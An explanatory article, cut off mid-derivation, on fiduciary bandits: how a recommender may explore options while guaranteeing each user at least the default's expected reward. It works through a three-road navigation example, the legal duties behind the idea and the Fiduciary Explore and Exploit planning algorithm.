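# Fiduciary recommendation when options must be tried to be known: guarantees against a default and against a fully informed policy

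## A recommender that learns only through the people it advises

Fiduciary recommendation is a problem in decision theory and game theory. A system advises people, one after another, on which of several options to take, and it learns what an option is worth only when somebody takes it. The system learns fastest if it sends some people to options that look poor. But a fiduciary, who is legally obliged to act in another person's interest, may not do this to one client to benefit the next. In *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019), Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues asked how much a system can still learn if it may never give anyone, in expectation, less than that person would have got by choosing alone.

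Navigation services are the usual example. The service cannot tell how congested a road is unless one of its users has driven it recently, and a driver who wants to get home has no reason to go and check. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) reports that the president and co-founder of Waze, an app that pools its users' speeds and positions, admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about that route. The driver who takes it supplies data that helps later drivers. The paper adds that the company has to watch how often it "sacrifices" drivers like this, or it will put them off using the app.

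### Options, priors and history

Write K for the number of options and T for the number of people who arrive. In each round one person arrives, the recommender suggests an option, the person takes it, and the recommender sees the reward, a number that is higher the better things went. The person is the *principal*, which is the lawyers' word for someone on whose behalf another acts. (Economists in this field often use the word the other way round, for the adviser, and call the people who receive the advice agents.)

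At the start, nobody knows the reward of any option, but everybody has a *prior* for each one, a probability distribution over the rewards it might have. The unknown reward of option i is Xᵢ, its prior mean is μᵢ, and the options are numbered so that μ₁ is the highest mean. A principal who had no adviser and knew only the priors would take option 1, which is therefore the *default*.

Suppose there are three roads home, and each road's reward is the number of minutes it saves. The first is equally likely to save any whole number of minutes from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20, and the third from 0 to 10. The prior means are 15, 10 and 5, and the first road is the default. Bahar and colleagues use nearly the same numbers.

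In the basic model, rewards are *static*, meaning that each road's reward is drawn at random once, before the first driver sets out, and is the same for every driver, so a single trip reveals it. The *history* is the list of options tried so far and the rewards they gave, which the recommender can see but the principals cannot. Given a history, an option's expected reward is its observed reward Rᵢ if someone has tried it and its prior mean μᵢ otherwise. The recommender can also choose a *portfolio*, a probability distribution over options, and draw its recommendation at random from it. A portfolio that puts 60% on the second road and 40% on the third, with both untried, has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 minutes.

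A recommender *exploits* when it recommends whatever looks best given the history so far, and *explores* when it recommends something else to learn from the trial. If it only exploits, it may never try a better option. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) shows this with a two-option case that also applies to the roads. Suppose the first driver takes the default and saves 12 minutes. The second road is expected to save 10 on average, so a driver who cares only about today's trip will not try it. No later driver will either, even if all of them can see how much time earlier drivers saved. Yet the second road would save more than 12 minutes in 8 of its 21 equally likely cases.

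Real roads are not static. When rewards are *noisy*, each trip gives a fresh draw around a mean, and the recommender has to learn that mean. By the standard confidence bound that Slivkins uses, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, estimating one option's mean to within 0.1 takes roughly 1,840 trials, while the static model needs only one. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers as *Fiduciary Bandits*, calls the static assumption limiting but keeps it to isolate the question of what a recommender may do to the people it learns from. The 2025 paper also treats the default slightly differently, as a separate option worth exactly zero, and some of the other options have higher prior means than the default.

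### Regret, and who pays for it

The usual yardstick for a learning recommender is *regret*, the total reward it loses relative to a stated comparison policy. The natural comparison is an *informed policy*, one that knows every option's reward from the start and always takes the best:

Regret(T) = T · V − E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward in round t, E is the expected value, and V is the highest of the K static rewards, or the highest mean if rewards are noisy. Averaging this over the priors gives the Bayesian regret.

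On the three roads, the informed policy takes whichever road turned out best and saves about 17.5 minutes per driver on average, against 15 for the default. A recommender that sends everyone down the default therefore loses about 2.5 minutes per driver, and its regret grows as long as drivers keep arriving. Bahar and colleagues give a simple remedy for when rewards are static and only total reward matters: try each option once, then repeat the best. The first three drivers can then expect to save 15, 10 and 5 minutes, everyone after them saves about 17.5 on average, and regret stops growing at about 22.6 minutes however many people arrive.

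Such problems are called *multi-armed bandits*, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithms for noisy rewards are less crude, but they too give some people an option partly to learn about it. Explore-first gives every option a fixed number of trials and then commits to the one with the best average. For two options and T users, Slivkins puts the right number at about T to the power 2/3, so with a million users each option gets 10,000 trials and some 10,000 people take the worse one. Epsilon-greedy spreads the trials out by giving user t a random option with probability t to the power −1/3, or one chance in ten for the thousandth user and one in a hundred for the millionth. A more refined algorithm, UCB1, always picks the option with the highest plausible mean given the data. An option with few trials has a wide margin of error, which raises its score,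 so UCB1, like Waze, sends people to a place partly because little is known about it.

All of this is sensible if the aim is to keep total regret small. Good bandit algorithms bring regret down to the order of the square root of T, so the average loss per person shrinks toward zero as more people arrive, but the early users' losses stay the same. Because regret is a sum, it does not show how rewards were divided among users. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the manager of an invented company who worries, correctly, that standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly", at least at first. Yet by Slivkins's account, the field began with the design of "ethical" medical trials, meant to yield useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients.

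### What a fiduciary owes

*Fiduciary Bandits* uses medicine and financial advice to motivate its problem. It says that a doctor would act unethically by recommending a treatment she considers inferior, even if doing so led to better medicine for everyone else, and that nobody wants a financial adviser who recommends doubtful stocks to improve a predictive model.

The main official statement of US investment advisers' fiduciary duty is the *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the federal securities regulator, the SEC. It divides the duty into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires an adviser to understand the client's objectives, investigate investments reasonably thoroughly, and reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the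 client's, and requires it either to remove conflicts of interest or to disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. This includes conflicts between clients. The SEC quotes a standard summary of agency law under which an agent, unless the principal consents, may not use its position to benefit itself "or a third party". An app that sends a driver down an unknown road for the benefit of later drivers fits that description fairly well. The duty applies to automated "robo-advisers" as much as to human ones.

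The Supreme Court of California addressed doctors' conflicts of interest in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukemia, and his doctor recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, the doctor had already arranged to obtain parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Although the operation had a medical purpose, the court held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect medical judgment. The court was concerned about a kind of exploration, in which a doctor with such an interest "may be tempted to order a scientifically useful procedure or test" that does the patient little or no good.

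Neither text forbids exploration outright. A client can consent to a conflict after full disclosure, but under the SEC's interpretation, consent does not release the adviser from acting in the client's best interest, and the client cannot waive the whole duty. The Supreme Court of California noted that no law stops doctors from doing research in the field they practice in. In a footnote, it said that "fiduciary" in this context means only that the doctor must disclose what is material to the patient's decision. Bahar and colleagues describe a stricter duty than either source does when they write that a fiduciary financial adviser must act "at all times for the sole benefit of her clients".

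### From the duty to a comparison of expected rewards

In the model, the duty requires each recommendation to have an expected reward at least as high as the default's, given everything in the history. Once someone has driven the default road, its reward is known to be R₁, so the minimum expected reward for every later recommendation is R₁ rather than the prior mean of 15.

It matters that the calculation uses the recommender's knowledge and not the principal's. Earlier work studied *incentive compatible* recommenders, whose advice a principal does best to follow when they know only the priors, the rules and the recommendation. These recommenders can explore only because the principal doesn't know what they know. A user who later learned what the system had known could fairly ask why it recommended something it believed to be worse. The fiduciary versions rule that out with varying strictness.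 *Ex-ante individual rationality* compares the portfolio as a whole with the default, *ex-post individual rationality* compares every option the portfolio might produce, and a *delegate* always picks the option with the highest expected reward.

The model does not capture all of fiduciary duty. It has no place for consent, so a driver who would happily scout a road for the common good cannot offer to. Requiring advice to be at least as good as the default is also a weaker demand than "best interest". An adviser who knows of an excellent fund but picks at random between it and a mediocre one may still meet the requirement, since the client would have done worse alone, but the SEC seems unlikely to accept that.

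The model also assumes a loyal recommender, which maximizes the principals' total reward and takes no commission. Much of fiduciary law exists because advisers' own interests conflict with their clients'. The model excludes that conflict, leaving only the conflict between one principal and the next. Kremer and colleagues defend a similar assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor, arguing that it earns its money from advertising, so it needs visitors and must serve the average visitor well to attract them. This is plausible for a ranking site that competes for traffic, but would be much less so for an adviser paid by the seller.

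The model also assumes that everyone knows the priors, and that the priors are correct and independent, so a jam on one road tells the recommender nothing about the next road over. Independence reduces each option's expected reward to either Rᵢ or μᵢ, but it is unlikely to hold for parallel streets. If the priors are wrong, the recommender's guarantee holds only within the model. Finally, the recommender has to observe every reward. Waze can measure a trip through the driver's phone, but a restaurant guide depends on what diners choose to report.

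### One principal served many times, or many served once

Under the policy that tries each road once, the second driver could expect to save 10 minutes and the third 5, where the default would have saved each of them 15. Exploration therefore loses 15 minutes in all. Each later driver gains about 2.5 minutes over the default, so six of them make up the loss. A single commuter who makes all nine trips breaks even and gains on every further day, but if nine strangers make them, the second and third drivers lose time for the benefit of the others and are never compensated.

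Like the commuter, the company in *Conservative Bandits* collects the rewards of its choices itself. It wants to test new versions of its web page without ever falling more than 10% below its usual revenue. Wu and colleagues therefore constrain the running total, so the company can build up a surplus with the default page and spend it on trials. The law leaves room for something similar, offsetting losses with gains, within one client's investments, because the SEC wants advice judged in the context of the whole portfolio the adviser manages for that client. An adviser cannot offset one client's losses with another client's gains and can only rely on disclosure and consent.

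Kremer and colleagues study people who each act once. In their best scheme for two static options, the number who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed bound however many people arrive, so the average reward approaches that of an informed policy. The argument for the scheme based on total reward therefore gets stronger with every arrival, but the few who took the worse option get nothing in return, since they have no later round in which to use what they found out.

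Bahar and colleagues describe their constraint as applying in each round, not to the cumulative reward, so the recommender must meet the floor for each person who arrives. A good prospect can still make up for a poor one, but only within the single portfolio from which that person's recommendation is drawn.

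## Four standards of loyalty, from always picking the apparent best to exploring freely

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues rank four standards for how strictly a recommender must match the default. The ranking depends on what each standard guarantees to every principal, regardless of how the others fare. From strictest to loosest, the standards are the delegate, which always picks the apparent best option; ex-post individual rationality; ex-ante individual rationality; and full exploration, which guarantees nothing to anyone.

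### The definitions

After a history h, the recommender draws option r with probability p(r), and the option's expected reward given h is E[Xᵣ | h].

A *delegate* chooses as the principal would choose if she knew everything the recommender knows. Its portfolio p has to do at least as well as every other portfolio q:

Σ p(r) · E[Xᵣ | h] ≥ Σ q(r) · E[Xᵣ | h], for every portfolio q

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a delegate puts all its probability on the option with the highest expected reward, or on several options if they tie. It sometimes tries something new, because an untried option is valued at its prior mean, which may be the highest available. But it does not consider what later principals would gain from the trial.

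*Ex-post individual rationality* (EPIR) replaces the comparison with the best option by a comparison with the default:

E[Xᵣ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h], for every option r with p(r) > 0

"Ex post" here means after the draw but before the trip. An EPIR recommender can still send a driver down a road that turns out badly. Whichever road is drawn only has to be at least as good as the default in expectation, given the recommender's information. A guarantee about the outcome itself would stop almost all exploration, because any untried road in the example might save no time.

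*Ex-ante individual rationality* (EAIR) makes the same comparison before the draw, for the portfolio as a whole:

Σ p(r) · E[Xᵣ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h]

*Full exploration* is the policy of trying every option once and then repeating the best, with no inequality to meet.

The three roads have prior means of 15, 10 and 5 minutes saved. Every recommender except full exploration has to start with the default, because before anyone has driven, the default's expected reward is 15 minutes, and any chance of recommending another road would lower the average below that. From the second driver on, the floor is R₁, the time the default road actually saved.

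All three inequalities condition on h, the recommender's own knowledge. Without that condition, a guarantee about a lottery is much weaker. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials*, design medical trials that assign treatments at random, and they require that every patient prefer joining the trial to whatever she could get outside it. But they calculate her preference from her own beliefs, which she forms without seeing earlier patients' results or knowing which treatment she will receive. If the early data suggest that both treatments are worse than staying out, the trial could still continue, because the patient's calculation averages over all the data the trial might have seen. An EAIR recommender would have to fall back on the default.

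### Why welfare rises as the standard loosens

Any delegate satisfies EPIR. The default is always one of the options it could pick, so whatever it picks has at least the default's expected reward. Any EPIR recommender satisfies EAIR, because if every option in a portfolio reaches the floor, their average does too. Each looser standard therefore admits every recommender that the stricter one admits, along with some others, and the best choice from a larger set cannot be worse. Bahar and colleagues write this as a chain, where OPT is the highest long-run average reward that a recommender can reach under each standard:

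OPT ≥ OPT(EAIR) ≥ OPT(EPIR) ≥ OPT(delegate)

With no standard to meet, full exploration attains OPT, since its K trials stop mattering to the average as more people arrive.

The inequalities can hold with equality, and whether two standards differ depends on the history. Suppose the default saves 4 minutes, the second road saves 9, and nobody has tried the third. An EPIR recommender may send the next driver down the third road, because it is expected to save 5 minutes, more than the default's 4. A delegate may not, because it knows the second road saves 9. If the default saves 8 minutes and nobody has tried the other two roads, an EAIR recommender may choose at random between those two, but an EPIR recommender may not include the third. If the default saves 12 minutes, only full exploration permits recommending another road.

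### Three roads when the default saves 8 minutes

Bahar and colleagues use the middle case, where the default is worth 8, to show why a recommender would want to randomize. They don't calculate the long-run values, but these are easy to work out from the priors (0 to 20 minutes for the second road, 0 to 10 for the third).

A delegate sends the second driver down the second road, which it expects to save 10 minutes. In 9 of the 21 equally likely cases this road saves 8 minutes or less, and later drivers can do no better than the default's 8. In the other 12 cases it saves between 9 and 20, and everyone takes it from then on. The third road's expected 5 minutes never beat what the recommender already has, so it stays untried. The long-run average is

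(9 × 8 + 9 + 10 + … + 20) / 21 = 246 / 21 ≈ 11.714 minutes per driver

An EPIR recommender does no better. The second road passes its test and the third fails, so it makes the same single trial.

EAIR permits a little more exploration, even if the recommender still starts by sending the second driver down the second road. Suppose that road saves 9 minutes. A portfolio with 75% on the second road and 25% on the third has an expected reward of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8, which just meets the floor. The recommender can offer this lottery to one driver after another until one is sent down the third road. The third road saves 10 minutes with probability 1/11, so the average in this case rises from 9 to 9 1/11. If the second road saves 10 minutes or more, the third cannot beat it, so there is no reason to try it. The long-run average is therefore (246 + 1/11) / 21, or about 11.719.

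If the second road saves 8 minutes or less, the recommender can no longer recommend the third. No known road then saves more than 8 minutes, so any portfolio that includes the third road falls below the floor. Only while the second road was untried could its prior mean, 2 minutes above the floor, have offset the third road's expected shortfall in a portfolio that included both.

A better plan spends the surplus at once. The recommender puts both untried roads in the second driver's portfolio, with probability q on the third:

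10 × (1 − q) + 5 × q ≥ 8, so q ≤ 0.4

With probability 0.6 the second road is selected, which puts the recommender in the same position as under the previous plan, with a long-run average of 11.719. With probability 0.4 the third road is selected. The next driver can then take the second road whatever the third one saved, because the second road's expected saving of 10 minutes exceeds 8. The recommender then has information on all three roads, and every later driver does as well as under an informed policy.

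The informed policy's average comes from the same 21 cases for the second road. In the 9 cases where that road saves 8 minutes or less, the better of the default and the third road saves 8.273 minutes on average. Where it saves exactly 9, the best road saves 9.091 on average. In the other 11 cases, no road beats the second. The informed policy saves (9 × 8.273 + 9.091 + 10 + 11 + … + 20) / 21 ≈ 11.835 minutes on average, so the best EAIR plan saves 0.6 × 11.719 + 0.4 × 11.835 ≈ 11.765. Adding the default to the portfolio would not help, because it would only delay the draw between the two untried roads.

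Repeating the calculation for two other values of the default shows how much the ranking depends on what the first driver finds. The entries are long-run minutes saved per driver.

| Recommender | Default saves 4 | Default saves 8 | Default saves 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default every time | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Delegate | 10.996 | 11.714 | 12 |
| EPIR | 11.082 | 11.714 | 12 |
| EAIR, second road first | 11.082 | 11.719 | 12 |
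| EAIR, best portfolio | 11.082 | 11.765 | 12 |
| Full exploration or informed policy | 11.082 | 11.835 | 13.714 |

When the default saves 4 minutes, both untried roads look better, so EPIR and EAIR allow the recommender to try everything. The delegate does slightly worse because it never tries the third road after finding that the second saves 6 minutes or more. (Its figure assumes that it tries the third road in a tie.) When the default saves more than 10 minutes, as it does for 20 of its 31 possible values, neither untried road looks good enough to include in any portfolio, so it makes no difference which of the three guarantees the recommender gives. If the default saves 12 minutes, for example, the drivers lose about 1.7 minutes each compared with an informed policy.

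In this example, with the default at 8, the second driver expects to save 10 minutes under a delegate but only 8 under the best EAIR portfolio, the same as without a recommender. In return, later drivers each save about 0.05 minutes (three seconds) more. Counting from the second driver, about 57 people must use the service before the total time saved under EAIR matches the delegate's. The case for EAIR over plain loyalty is weak here, though Bahar and colleagues construct other cases in which the difference is many times larger.

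### A promise about the lottery

The abstract of *Fiduciary Bandits* describes a system that can "never recommend any action that it knows yields lower reward in expectation" than the principal would get alone. This describes EPIR. The paper's main standard, EAIR, requires only that the lottery be good enough before the draw, so the action drawn can be one already known to be worse in expectation than the default. When the default saves 8 minutes, the best EAIR recommender gives such a recommendation two times in five. It tells the second driver to take the third road, which saves 5 minutes in expectation, although her usual road is known to save 8.

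The introduction to the same paper explains that the guarantee applies to the distribution from which the recommendation is drawn. In their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues stress that the draw may land on an option with a negative expected reward, which in that model means one worse than the default. The definitions and proofs are consistent with each other, and only the summary is too strong. A reader who saw only the summary would expect a protection that the second driver does not have.

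How much the difference matters depends on what she agreed to. A lottery with some bad tickets can still be a fair deal, and someone who accepts it knowing the odds has little to complain about if she draws one. Randomized medical trials rest on this kind of agreement. As Li and Slivkins note, a trial has to fix its design in advance and reveal it to the patients, who therefore accept the randomization before they receive any particular treatment. The driver can't agree in this way, because principals in the 2025 model see only the option drawn, not the portfolio. She learns only that the app recommends the third road. If she later saw the information behind that recommendation, she could complain just as a user of an incentive compatible recommender could. A defender of the app could reply that she had a 60% chance of a road better than her own, which is more than an ordinary exploring system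 could offer her, but I would not expect that to satisfy someone who never agreed to the draw.

It also matters who makes the draw. In both the 2025 paper and its forerunner, *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020), the recommender commits to a portfolio and a third party, "Nature", flips the coins. On that reading, the recommender chooses only the lottery, never the bad road itself. A real service would probably run its own random number generator, and the inequality would not stop it from redrawing until the third road came up. An auditor could not detect this from the results. Rewards are static, so the 60/40 lottery runs only once, and a single draw gives almost no evidence about the odds. The auditor would need a record of the portfolio made before the draw, whereas checking EPIR takes only the history and the recommendation.

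Trust law has a parallel that seems to favor EAIR. Under Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025), a trustee's decisions about single assets are judged as part of the whole portfolio and its overall strategy, so a risky asset may be acceptable in a portfolio even if it would not be acceptable alone. But the beneficiary of a trust holds all the assets at once. If 60% of her money were in an asset that paid like the second road and 40% in one that paid like the third, a good return on one could offset a poor return on the other. The driver takes only one road, so no other return can offset a poor one. The lottery and the mixed holding both have an expected reward of 8, but the lottery's variance is 32 and the mixed holding's is 14.8.

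The floor is also lower for people with poor alternatives. If a driver's usual road is known to save only 6 minutes, an EAIR recommender can give her the third road with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4. Bahar and colleagues note in a footnote that different defaults can only raise total welfare, because they let the recommender explore more options, but the extra exploration falls on the people with the worst defaults.

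### Why settle for less than a delegate

Bahar and colleagues regard the delegate as the true fiduciary standard because it uses all its knowledge in the client's interest. They move away from it because such a recommender "is rarely able to learn anything". The example of the three roads partly supports this. A delegate could try the third road in about 6% of cases, averaged over the possible savings from the first two, even if it always chose the third in a tie. EPIR would allow a trial in 19% of cases and EAIR in 31%.

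The 2020 paper gives a related reason for preferring EAIR to EPIR. If a recommender may never draw an option with an expected reward below the default's, it can never learn about any such option, and there is nothing left to plan. Bahar and colleagues call their constraint a compromise that allows "bad" options only in a mixture with good ones. They also describe it as perhaps the strictest safety constraint that still allows learning, and say that fiduciary duty allows no learning. Both descriptions are too strong, because a delegate and an EPIR recommender can also learn. With the default at 8 minutes, each tries the second road once, which raises the long-run average from 8 to 11.714, and EAIR adds another 0.05.

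Bahar and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that the delegate's guarantee sometimes cannot be relaxed, and they give banking and health care as examples. People most often rely on an adviser with a duty of loyalty in those fields, so EAIR applies less widely than the paper's title suggests. It is better suited to services such as navigation, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes and users have not signed an advisory agreement.

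### What an expected value leaves out

Even a driver with no other objection to the 60/40 lottery might object to its risk. Its expected saving is the same as her usual road's, but it would save her less than 8 minutes about 52% of the time and more about 42% of the time. If she has a flight to catch, she may well prefer the certain 8 minutes. EAIR treats the two as equal because it compares only averages. EPIR doesn't rule out this risk either, because it allows the second road on its own, and that road saves less than 8 minutes in 8 of its 21 cases.

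In the discussion that closes their 2025 paper, Bahar and colleagues suggest replacing the reward X in the constraint with f(X), where the function f expresses how much a given reward is worth to the principal. Their default is worth zero, so they require the expected value of f(X) to be at least zero. For a default that saves R₁ minutes, the corresponding condition is

Σ p(r) · E[f(Xᵣ) | h] ≥ f(R₁)

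If f flattens as rewards rise, the principal is risk-averse, because lost minutes count for more than gained ones. If f gets steeper, she is risk-seeking. The researchers add that their planning results still hold after this change as long as f agrees with the ranking of risky options those results depend on.

They give no worked case, but the road example can serve as one. Let f be the square root, a mild form of risk aversion. The default's 8 minutes are then worth 2.828, the second road 2.936 on average, and the third 2.043. The second road still passes on its own, but the largest permitted probability for the third falls from 40% to about 12%, and the long-run average falls from 11.765 to 11.733. If f is instead the logarithm of one plus the reward, which is somewhat more cautious, the default is worth 2.197 and the second road only 2.161, so the recommender may not try either road. Every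 driver then saves 8 minutes, although a single trial would have raised the average by almost 4. This modest change in the second driver's attitude to risk removes nearly all the benefit to the drivers after her.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated maze. A short path brings a higher reward and costs less on average, but a guard sometimes appears on it. A longer path has a fixed cost within the safety limit. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-neutral learner took the short path, while a risk-averse one took neither and never reached the goal. The researchers think the risk-averse learner overestimated the cost of the long path because it had explored too cautiously. The recommender on the three roads, by contrast, stops even though its priors are correct.

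A single f also assumes that all principals feel the same about risk, or that the recommender knows how they differ. Li and Slivkins ask patients in their trials about their private preferences, and design the trials so that patients do best by answering truthfully. Something similar might work for a navigation app. A driver could say she has a flight to catch, and the app could leave her out of its experiments.

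Changing f does not answer the objection about the lottery, because the condition still applies before the draw. With the square root, the second driver has a 12% chance of getting the third road, which the recommender's information shows is worse for her even by her own measure. To rule that out, the recommender would have to apply f to each option separately, as EPIR does with the plain reward. It could then offer her the second road but not the third.

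## Choosing what to explore first: the Fiduciary Explore and Exploit algorithm

In the three-road example, the second road's prior mean could offset the third road's shortfall only until someone tried the second road. The order of the trials therefore affects how much an EAIR recommender can ever learn. Bahar and colleagues' algorithm, Fiduciary Explore and Exploit, computes the best order in advance and then follows it.

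### How a good option goes to waste

The worked example in *Fiduciary Bandits* has four options. The reward of option one, the default, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 40. The rewards of the other three are distributed in the same way over 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, so the prior means are 20, 15, 10 and 5. In the paper the default turns out to give 6, but the order of trials matters more if it gives 12.

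In that case option two's expected reward is 3 above the floor, option three's is 2 below it, and option four's is 7 below it. Option four is also useless, because it never gives more than 10.

Recommending option two on its own next has an expected reward of 15, but it can rule out ever trying option three. Option two gives 12 or less in 13 of its 31 equally likely cases. In those cases, no portfolio containing option three reaches the floor, so everyone gets 12 from then on, even if option three would have given 20.

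Suppose the recommender instead picks option two with probability 0.4 and option three with probability 0.6. The expected reward is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12, which just meets the floor. If option three comes up, option two is still untried and still looks better than the default, so the next person can take it, and the recommender learns both rewards. It loses the chance to try option three only if option two comes up first and disappoints.

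It also matters which option is paired with option two. A mix with probability 0.7 on option two and 0.3 on option four also has an expected reward of 12, but it risks using up option two to try an option that cannot help anyone. The table compares the three ways to start. In the second row, if option four is drawn, the recommender then mixes options two and three.

| Second person's portfolio | Chance that option two comes up before option three | Long-run average reward |
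|---|---|---|
| Option two alone | 100% | 17.65 |
| Options two and four | 82% | 17.77 |
| Options two and three | 40% | 18.08 |
| (Informed policy) | | 18.36 |

In their 2020 paper, Bahar and colleagues call the options that look better than the default a "budget" for exploring the others. Their example has a default worth 0 and four other options with normally distributed rewards, with means of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a variance of 1. A recommender that tries the first two alone and finds both negative can never try the other two, even if both are positive. The 2025 paper repeats the example. Bahar and colleagues call the probability that the first two are negative and the other two positive "non-negligible", but it is about 1 in 77,000, or 1 in 1,560 if at least one of the other two has to be positive. The order of trials matters much more when the promising options often turn out worse than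 the default, as option two does 42% of the time when the default is 12.

### Three phases

In the first phase, the first person takes the default, which reveals its reward, R₁. Each later person gets an option drawn from a portfolio of untried options, and the portfolio's expected reward must be at least R₁. The phase ends when some option beats the default or when no remaining portfolio meets that minimum.

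Exploration can end immediately. In 25 of the 41 possible cases in the four-option example, the default gives more than 15, and no untried option looks good enough to start with. In another 6 cases the default gives 5 or less, so every untried option reaches the floor on its own and the order makes no difference. Planning can only matter in the remaining 10 cases, when the default gives between 6 and 15.

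The second phase begins once an option has beaten the default. Write M for the best reward seen so far, and take an untried option i whose prior mean μᵢ is below the floor. The recommender gives the next person option i with probability q and the best known option otherwise. To meet the floor it needs

q · μᵢ + (1 − q) · M ≥ R₁, so q ≤ (M − R₁) / (M − μᵢ)

The algorithm uses the largest q allowed. For example, if the default gave 12 and option two gave 16, the recommender can offer option three with probability (16 − 12) / (16 − 10) = 2/3. If option two gave only 13, the probability would be 1/3.

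The recommender repeats the draw with one person after another until option i comes up, as with the 75/25 lottery on the roads. This takes 1/q people on average, which is 1.5 in the first example and 3 in the second.

Two kinds of untried option don't need a lottery. The recommender skips any option that cannot beat M and recommends outright any option whose prior mean is at least R₁. *Fiduciary Bandits* lets the second phase take the untried options in any order. The 2020 version of the algorithm first tries those that look better than the default, which seems sensible because one of them may raise M. A higher M shortens the later lotteries and sometimes makes them unnecessary. For example, if the default gave 6, option three gave 7 and option two then gives 20, nobody has to try option four.

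In the third phase, everyone gets the best option found.

A lottery in the second phase gives people only the default's value in expectation, even though the recommender already knows a better option. If the default is worth 12 and option two is worth 16, a delegate would give everyone 16, while Fiduciary Explore and Exploit gives each person a portfolio with an expected value of exactly 12 until someone has tried option three. The algorithm uses the entire surplus over the default for exploration.

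### The first phase as a planning problem

Once an option has beaten the default, the recommender can eventually try everything worth trying, whatever the order, so only the first phase needs a plan. Bahar and colleagues treat this phase as a goal Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At each step the planner is in some *state* and chooses an *action*, and chance then determines the next state. "Goal" means that payoffs come only at the end, in states where no action is left.

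A state has to contain whatever matters for the future. Bahar and colleagues show that three items are enough, without a full record of the options tried and their rewards: the set U of untried options, the default's reward R₁ and the best reward seen, M. Rewards are independent, so the options that have failed carry no information about the rest, and none of them can raise a portfolio above the floor. If a plan acted differently after two histories with the same three items, the planner could use the better continuation after both and lose nothing. During the first phase nothing has yet beaten the default, so M equals R₁ and the state needs only one number for both.

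The permitted actions are the portfolios the recommender may use. At the start there is only one, the default. If M is greater than R₁, the phase is over and there are none. Otherwise the planner can choose any probabilities p(i) over the untried options that satisfy

Σ p(i) · μᵢ ≥ R₁, summing over the options in U

The algorithm leaves out options it has already tried, because drawing the default would only cause delay and the other tried options are no better than the default. The phase also ends if no portfolio of untried options meets the inequality.

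Each transition depends on which option is randomly chosen and what reward it gives. From a given state, the next person tries option i and gets reward c with probability p(i) · Pr(Xᵢ = c). Option i then leaves the untried set, and M rises to c if c is higher.

The terminal reward is what later people will get per head in the long run. If nothing has beaten the default, this is R₁. If something has, the second phase will uncover every remaining option that could be better, so the terminal reward is

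E[max(M, the highest reward among the options in U)]

The model gives credit for options that nobody has tried yet, since reaching this state means the recommender will be able to try them.

Because payoffs come only at the end, the planner gives no weight to what people receive during exploration, as long as their portfolios meet the floor. It would reduce what the second person receives all the way to the floor for the smallest permanent gain to everyone later. This hardly affects the average when there are millions of users, but the plan may be a poor one for a service with a few hundred.

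### Why two options are enough

There are infinitely many permitted portfolios, since the probabilities can take any values that add up to one and meet the floor. But the planner only needs to consider portfolios with one or two options.

The reason is that a portfolio's value is an average. Once option i is drawn, what happens next does not depend on how likely it was to be drawn. The portfolio's value is therefore Σ p(i) · Wᵢ, where Wᵢ is the expected terminal reward after drawing option i. If a complicated portfolio is a lottery over simpler permitted ones, its value is the average of their values, so at least one of the simpler ones is at least as good.

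Bahar and colleagues prove that every permitted portfolio breaks up in this way. Their procedure pairs an option below the floor with one above it, in proportions that make the pair's expected reward exactly R₁. It moves probability from the portfolio into that pair until one of the two options has none left, then forms another pair. Because the whole portfolio meets the floor, the options above it have enough surplus to cover the shortfall of those below. The options left at the end each meet the floor on their own.

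Suppose the default gave 6, so that options two, three and four lie 9 above the floor, 4 above it and 1 below it. Take a portfolio with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, whose expected reward is 7.5. Option three's 0.1 can offset 0.4 of option four, since 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 × 1. The remaining 0.3 of option four needs 1/30 of option two, and 1/6 of option two is left over. The portfolio is therefore the same as the following lottery:

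- with probability 1/2, a portfolio of options three and four with weights 0.2 and 0.8
- with probability 1/3, a portfolio of options two and four with weights 0.1 and 0.9
- with probability 1/6, option two alone

Each of the three meets the floor by itself. The recommender can pick the one with the highest value and use it every time.

The weights in a two-option portfolio follow from the requirement that its expected reward equal the floor. If μᵢ is above R₁ and μᵣ is below it, then

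p(i) = (R₁ − μᵣ) / (μᵢ − μᵣ) and p(r) = (μᵢ − R₁) / (μᵢ − μᵣ)

Each option's weight is proportional to the *other* option's distance from the floor. So an option only slightly below the floor gets most of the probability, as option four does when the default gives 6.

These weights give the poor option the highest probability that the floor allows. By the same averaging argument, the best choice within a pair is always either this mix or the better option alone. For the 2025 model, Bahar and colleagues prove that some optimal plan always mixes as long as both kinds of untried option remain. Intuitively, if the poor option comes up, the recommender learns about it and still has the good option to use later.

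### Working backward from the last option

With a finite list of portfolios to compare, the planner can use *dynamic programming*, which solves the smallest cases first and reuses their answers in larger ones. The planner starts with states in which one option is untried, then moves to states with two untried options, and so on up to the full set.

Write W(U) for the value of the best plan when U is the set of untried options and nothing has yet beaten R₁. If option i comes up, the value is

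Wᵢ(U) = Σ Pr(Xᵢ = c) · W(U without i), over rewards c ≤ R₁
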